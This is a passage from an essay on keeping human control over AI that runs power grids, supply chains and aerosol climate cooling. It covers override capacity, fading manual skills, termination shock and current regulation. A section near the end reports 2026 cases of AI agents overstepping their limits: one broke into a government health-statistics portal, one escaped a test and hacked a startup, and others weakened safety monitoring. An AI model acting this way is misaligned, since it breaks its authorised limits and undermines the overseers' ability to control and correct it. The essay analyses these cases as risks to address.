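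*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people would still own the machines. Even if wages disappeared, the income would go to the owners of capital, and governments could tax it. A small number of investors, executives and officials would have enormous power, but they would be human. They would also have AI advisers to warn them if they were losing control, and they would be few enough to coordinate a response. The essay guesses that all humans losing power, even though AI reliably follows instructions, is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI that doesn't reliably follow instructions.

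The essay adds that a slow process would give people time to react, and that giving decisions to AI could be good if AI made better ones than people do.

Defenders of the original argument can reply that ownership is only as secure as the state that protects it. Someone who lives entirely on investments can't earn back lost savings the way a worker can. Formal authority can also outlast real power, as with the British king, who still approves every new law but decides none of them. However, earlier kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution rather than through a quiet, gradual decline.

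Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as protest and political conflict. People react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. American legislators, for example, are already trying to ban a form of climate engineering that nobody has used on a large scale.

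That kind of resistance works best while people still have something to withhold, so its existence is a stronger reason to set limits on a controller early than to assume that people could impose them later.

There is better evidence that power is concentrating in the hands of a few people than that humans as a whole are losing it. Musk's refusal to activate Starlink near Crimea and the US restrictions on chip exports are real cases of concentrated power, while a general loss of human power is still a forecast.

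### What central operators have achieved

Central control has also benefited the people who depend on it. Before the First World War, Greater London had about 70 power stations and ten different frequencies, so a motor that worked in one district might not work in the next. In 1926 Parliament created the Central Electricity Board, which built a national grid and told selected stations when to run. Companies and local councils still owned the stations. Sharing spare capacity between areas made electricity cheaper to generate.

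Keeping a power grid separate can be dangerous. Texas kept its main grid largely isolated from its neighbours, partly to avoid federal regulation. During a severe freeze in February 2021, ERCOT, which runs that grid, cut off as much as 20,000 MW of demand and could import only about 1,200 MW. The state counted 246 deaths from the storm. El Paso, which is in Texas but on the western American grid, had few outages. More connections would have solved only part of the problem, since some neighbouring grids were also short of power and El Paso had prepared its equipment better for the cold.

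Regulation can also limit how owners use essential equipment. Since 1996, US federal rules have required the owners of transmission lines to carry their rivals' electricity on the same terms as their own. A company that owns the only line into a town therefore can't legally use it to keep competitors out.

A regulated company can try to change the rules. FirstEnergy, the Ohio utility whose alarm software failed in 2003, admitted to a bribery scheme that paid about $60 million to a group controlled by the speaker of the Ohio House of Representatives. In 2019 the state passed a law that required electricity customers to pay more than $1 billion to rescue two nuclear plants. A jury convicted the speaker in 2023.

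Prosecutors could act against FirstEnergy because it operated under a government with courts and police, but a planetary operator would have no such government above it.

### Polycentric governance

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied polycentric governance, an alternative to both central control and private ownership in which many bodies make decisions independently but adjust to one another under shared rules. She found fishing villages, forest communities and groups of farmers that had managed a common resource this way for generations.

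Elinor Ostrom didn't think that small was always better, because the best size depends on the task. In her research on American police in the 1970s, small departments usually served neighbourhoods at least as well as large ones, but it made sense for them to share a crime laboratory.

Lasting arrangements tended to share certain features. It was clear who could use the resource, the rules suited local conditions, and users helped write them. Somebody monitored what people took, and penalties for breaking the rules started small.

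Electricity and freight suit decentralised control fairly well. Regional operators can run their own grids, trade power and agree on technical standards, while companies choose their own suppliers. Cutting emissions partly suits it too. Ostrom argued in 2009 that cities and states need not wait for a global treaty, because burning less fuel also gives them cleaner air.

Aerosol cooling is poorly suited to control by independent local bodies. Everyone would share one layer of particles, so rules couldn't vary much with local conditions, and bodies that wanted different temperatures could end up counteracting each other's efforts. Countries would have to agree on one target.

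*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes a polycentric system for AI itself. It treats some AI systems as a fourth centre of power alongside people, states and businesses, without claiming that the systems are persons. Authority would be divided among the four through checks and balances, as in a federal constitution. The paper counts economic, physical and legal power, as well as power over what people know and over the stories a society tells about itself.

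The proposal by Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues might help a country decide how much authority to give an AI system that runs its grid. But they assume the institutions of a liberal democracy, which many of the governments that would share a climate controller don't have. Treating the AI as a separate centre of power could also help its owner avoid blame.

A climate programme could instead divide its tasks while keeping a single target. An international body could set the temperature, several countries could own the aircraft, and independent scientists could measure and publish the results. Two or more suppliers could provide the AI models. If five countries each owned a fifth of a fleet with no spare capacity, none of them could double the dose alone. If one withdrew, the cooling effort would fall by a fifth until the others flew 25% more.

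Dividing the service among several participants would weaken the link between dependence and power, because no single participant could supply or withhold all of it. It would also be slower and more expensive, and each participant could demand something in return for cooperating. The United States and China could still build complete programmes of their own, so the division would last only as long as both preferred it.

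## Keeping the ability to overrule and stop the system

Dividing a control system among several owners limits what any one of them can demand but doesn't guarantee that people can stop the system when it goes wrong. A law or contract may give them the right to stop it, but whether they can use that right depends on the staff, equipment and stocks they still have.

### What control requires

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed the literature and found no agreed definition of losing control of AI. Many definitions concern the AI itself. For example, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". That wording leaves out cases in which people can shut a model down but can't manage without it.

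In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. People can lose control in this sense without any AI gaining it, for example when fake AI-generated evidence overwhelms a court.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) adds the problem of dependence. An organisation may keep legal authority over a system and physical access to it, yet find it very hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. Combining the two papers gives four conditions for human control: people must be able to observe what the system is doing, decide in time, act on their decision and bear the consequences.

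Any of these conditions can fail while a formal override still exists. In the 2003 blackout, FirstEnergy's operators could have cut off some customers in time, but without working alarms they didn't know they needed to.

In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots then had full authority over the aircraft, but they didn't recognise that it had stalled, and it hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

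In December 2015, hackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies. Some operators watched the hackers move the cursor across their screens and open circuit breakers while their own mouse didn't respond. They could see the problem and knew what to do, but they couldn't act from the control room.

An override can work and still be useless if stopping the system costs too much. Suppose an operator suspects a fault that would cause $200 million of damage unless the system is stopped. If stopping costs $2 million, it is worth doing when the chance of a fault is above 1%. If the company has since dismissed the people who could do the work by hand, and stopping now costs $100 million, the chance has to be above 50%. The operator then needs far stronger evidence to justify stopping the system, and may get it too late.

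### Running a grid by hand

Ukraine's electricity companies restored power within about six hours. Their crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, which they could do because the equipment still had manual switches and the crews knew how to use them.

Switching off AI would not black out most grids today, because frequency response and dispatch work without it. An operator that replaced its conventional dispatch software with a learned model would need to keep the old software ready to take over.

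Going back to dispatching by telephone would be much harder. ERCOT manages about 1,250 generating units in Texas, and software normally recalculates their dispatch every five minutes. If each call took a minute, 20 people would need just over an hour to give every unit one new instruction. A grid run this way would need more spare capacity and simpler schedules. Operators couldn't control a million electric car chargers by telephone, so the chargers would need a safe default setting.

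Restarting a grid after a total blackout is even harder, because most power stations need electricity for their own pumps and controls. Operators begin with a few stations that can start from batteries or diesel engines, an ability called black start. They use these stations to power a line, start a larger station and reconnect customers in small blocks.

The blocks have to be small because adding demand lowers the frequency more on a small grid than on a large one. Suppose a small grid's stations add 100 MW of output for every hertz the frequency falls. Connecting a town that uses 50 MW would lower the frequency by 0.5 Hz, compared with 0.01 Hz on a large grid whose stations add 5,000 MW per hertz. Portugal restored power this way after the April 2025 blackout, starting from two stations with black-start ability.

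An AI system could help plan a grid restart, but it might be unavailable because its data centre and communications also need electricity. Control room operators therefore have to be able to restart the grid without it.

### Skills that fade

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why people struggle to take over from automated systems. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest, which often includes the hardest task, taking over when the machine fails. Operators get the least practice at this, and people lose skills they don't use. They are also poor at watching for rare events.

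Bainbridge also noted that operators often came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who takes over from an automatic system in an emergency gets no such preparation. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people rarely have to step in.

Experiments show that some skills fade faster than others. In 2014 Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with much of the automation switched off. Their ability to handle the controls and scan the instruments was mostly intact, but they had more trouble keeping track of the plane's position and working out what to do next. If grid operators are similar, they might remember how to open a breaker but be slower to see which one to open.

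Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors to groups at random, so something other than AI use may explain part of the fall.

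There is much less direct evidence from control rooms that use AI, partly because few have used it for long. The best response is probably regular practice in simulators, as airlines and nuclear plants already do. Operators could also run the real system by hand for a few hours at quiet times. Both cost money, and a company that bought AI to save on staff may be reluctant to pay people to practise working without it.

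### Supply chains without planners or stocks

People have more time to take over a supply chain than a power grid, whose frequency can collapse within seconds. In June 2017 malicious software disabled the computers of Maersk, then the world's largest container shipping line. Staff took bookings by hand while engineers reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. According to its chairman, the company still carried about 80% of its normal volume.

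Maersk had thousands of employees who knew its customers and routes. A company whose AI agents had handled its bookings for ten years might still have the right to switch them off but have few people who could take over.

Manual work is slow and expensive, even with experienced staff. After hackers attacked the British retailer Marks & Spencer in April 2025, the company stopped taking online orders for 46 days and its staff tracked food with pen and paper. It expected the attack to reduce its profit by about £300 million before insurance and other savings.

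Spare stock gives companies time to replace an AI planning system after they stop it. If a shop holds three days of stock and its staff need ten days to organise manual ordering, its shelves will be empty for about a week. One of the main attractions of AI planning is that it lets companies hold less stock, but this also leaves them less time to replace the AI.

If many companies switched off the same agents at once, they would also order more stock as a precaution. If every shop tried to raise its stock from five days of sales to ten within a week, orders that week would be 71% above normal. Suppliers might treat the surge as real demand, which is how a bullwhip effect starts. Companies could reduce this risk by switching back in stages and telling suppliers which orders were only for rebuilding stock.

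### Termination shock

Stopping a large aerosol programme would do little harm soon after it began but a great deal later, because greenhouse gases would keep accumulating while the aerosols hid the warming they cause. That warming would appear once the particles fell out of the air.

McCusker, Armour and colleagues (2014), in *Rapid and extensive warming following cessation of solar radiation management*, simulated an aerosol programme that began in 2035 and stopped in 2060 while emissions stayed very high. The Earth warmed by almost 4 °C in the 30 years after the stop, compared with less than 2 °C over the same years in a simulation that never used aerosols. It warmed by 1.16 °C per decade over the first 20 years, about six times the rate observed since 1975, and by about 3 °C per decade over the first five. Almost half of the land became drier, even though global rainfall increased.

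The simulation by McCusker and colleagues shows something close to the worst case. It used a very high emissions pathway, and they found that the rate of warming depended mainly on the background level of greenhouse gases. They also removed all the aerosol at once, whereas real particles would take a year or two to disappear.

That delay gives operators time to resume. The table uses the energy-balance model from the discussion of aerosol controllers. The calculation is for a programme that offsets 3.7 watts per square metre, or about 3.1 °C of eventual warming, with 37% of the aerosol assumed to remain after a year.

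| Time since the last flight | Aerosol remaining | Warming so far |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 78% | 0.02 °C |
| 6 months | 61% | 0.06 °C |
| 1 year | 37% | 0.2 °C |
| 2 years | 14% | 0.6 °C |
| 5 years | under 1% | 1.6 °C |

This model leaves out the deep ocean and the faster heating of land, so a full climate model would probably show warming somewhat sooner at first and more slowly later. SRM360's *What Is Termination Shock?* cites a study in which a one-year interruption reduced the cooling by about 20%, and the cooling recovered quickly once flights resumed. With marine cloud brightening, the effect on clouds would fade within days, so operators would have only weeks to respond.

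Parker and Irvine (2018), in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, argue that a termination shock requires the cooling to be large, stop suddenly, and stay off for many months or longer. They use a threshold of 0.2 °C of extra warming per decade. About half of the warming from a sudden change appears within ten years, so a programme that cools the Earth by less than about 0.4 °C could stop overnight without crossing that threshold.

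A larger programme could stop safely only by winding down gradually. The people in charge could decide to end it at any time, but phasing out 2 °C of cooling at 0.2 °C per decade would take another century of flights. Removing carbon dioxide from the air could shorten that time.

The world has already removed some cooling by accident. Ships used to burn high-sulphur fuel, whose emissions formed particles that brightened clouds. In 2020 new rules cut international shipping's sulphur dioxide emissions by about 80%. Yuan, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Abrupt reduction in shipping emission as an inadvertent geoengineering termination shock*, estimate that this added about 0.2 watts per square metre of heating over the oceans. In the energy-balance model, that would eventually warm the Earth by roughly 0.1 °C, too little to count as a termination shock by Parker and Irvine's standard. But regulators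 made the change to protect people's health, so a government might end a deliberate cooling programme for reasons that have little to do with temperature.

### How likely a sudden stop would be

Parker and Irvine think a termination shock is much less likely than earlier writers assumed. Hundreds of aircraft would probably fly from bases around the world, which makes it hard for an earthquake or a bomb to stop them all. If several countries kept spare aircraft, any of them could resume the flights within the first few months.

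They also think that few disasters would make the programme unaffordable. They assume it would cost $50 billion in its first year, including the aircraft. The world economy would have to shrink by more than 90% before this cost exceeded 1% of the combined income of the 20 largest economies. By comparison, the Second World War reduced Europe's income by 21%. Even the programme's opponents would have a reason to prefer ending it gradually, just as people who dislike a nuclear plant don't want it to melt down.

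McKinnon, in *The Panglossian politics of the geoclique*, replies that governments may not do the right thing even when they can afford to. They could have afforded to do much more about climate change than they did. Spreading the programme across countries might also fail to protect it. If China made the aircraft and Russia made the nozzles, a disaster in either country could stop the whole programme.

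McKinnon argues that backup fleets could even make a sudden stop more likely. The owner of a spare fleet would gain control of the world's temperature if the main fleet failed, and so would have a reason to sabotage it. Parker and Irvine offer a more hopeful comparison with satellite navigation, where Europe, China and Russia built their own systems although they could already use the American GPS. But disabling GPS wouldn't let a government set the world's temperature, so the comparison doesn't remove McKinnon's worry.

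McKinnon doesn't challenge the estimate that operators would have months to resume the cooling, so the main dispute is about politics. Parker and Irvine acknowledge that societies sometimes fail to take obvious precautions, as with the flood defences of New Orleans. They also accept that the safeguard against a sudden stop would disadvantage people the programme harms. If several powerful countries could each keep the cooling going, a poor country suffering from drought could not make them end it.

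Nobody has good evidence for a numerical probability. *The Geoengineering Put* (2026), an economic model, assumes a 0.5% chance each year that the programme ends and never restarts, which amounts to a 22% chance over 50 years and 39% over a century. The 0.5% figure is a modelling assumption, not an estimate from past events.

Joint control would weaken the best safeguard, which is having time to resume aerosol flights after they stop. Parker and Irvine note that a cyberattack might disable a whole aerosol system at once. If the same controller also ran electricity and freight, its failure could leave governments trying to restore power and food deliveries during the same months they needed to fuel and launch aircraft. Separate fleets with independent controllers would help, as would keeping enough fuel and sulphur at each base for a year of flights.

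### AI agents that exceeded their instructions in 2026

All of this assumes that AI systems stay within the limits people set for them, but in 2026 several did not. The best-documented case began on 19 June, when an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian government body and turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It broke into the portal and retrieved both public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

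The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or passwords. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and said its models had accessed government websites without authorisation during training and evaluation.

People took much longer to respond than the agent took to break in. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review covering billions of runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, it emailed the agency responsible for Medicare at an address meant for public tips. Agency staff found the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reported that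 the prime minister called the incident "obviously unacceptable".

In a separate case that became public in July, an OpenAI agent left a test, reached the open internet and hacked a startup, according to Science Media Centre's *OpenAI agent hacks startup by itself*. ABC News reported in October that OpenAI had described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

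These cases don't show that an AI agent could take over a power grid. The Medicare portal published statistics and didn't control any equipment. Companies often separate industrial controls from the internet, and the known breaches caused no physical damage.

But they do show that giving an agent a harmless task is not enough to keep it within its limits. An agent that runs infrastructure would have less need to break in, because its owner would already have given it access to the equipment. Software outside the agent should therefore enforce the agent's limits, as it did in the Greek grid experiment.

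If a company needs weeks to find out what its agent did, a person with the power to stop the agent may not know there is a reason to do so. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

### The rules in December 2026

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed legal requirements for human control. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they serve as safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Their makers must design them so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them safely. Companies that use them must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. These rules were to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone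 them until 2 December 2027.

It is unclear how much of a grid's AI the Act would cover. The Act defines safety components to include parts whose failure endangers people or property. But its preamble describes safety components of infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that protect the infrastructure but aren't necessary for it to function, such as water-pressure monitors. A program that dispatches power stations is necessary for the grid to function, so its supplier might argue that the rules don't apply.

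In North America, NERC's binding reliability standards barely cover AI, but they protect some of the ability to work without it. They require certified operators, plans for restarting the grid and regular training in restarting it. Grid operators must also have their black-start stations tested at least every three years. In voluntary guidance on AI in real-time operations, NERC favours using it to support operators, not replace them.

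In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand published non-binding joint guidance on AI in industrial control systems. They advise operators to keep people responsible for decisions, plan for the AI to fail safely and maintain manual skills. They also say that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these systems. In July 2026, Australia's cybersecurity agency, ASD (2026), issued non-binding advice to give AI agents more autonomy only as confidence in them grows, though that advice was about cyber defence.

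The United States and China have made only broad statements about human control of AI, and none sets out what it would require for a power grid or an aerosol fleet. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in November 2026, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to China's account. The US Treasury secretary said they had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this.

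The largest gap in these rules is that they do little to ensure operators can cope once a system is stopped. The EU's AI Act requires a way to halt a high-risk system but doesn't require the company to keep enough staff and stock to manage without it. NERC's standards come closest to closing this gap, because they require operators to prepare for a blackout, but they cover only electricity in North America. None of the rules described here requires a retailer to keep human planners or an aerosol operator to maintain a spare fleet and a plan for winding down.

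None of them specifies who could stop a system that ran power grids, freight and aerosol flights across many countries. A European regulator could order a company to switch off its part but would have no authority over the parts elsewhere. Governments would need to agree in advance on who could order a stop, which services would continue by hand and who would keep the aircraft flying.
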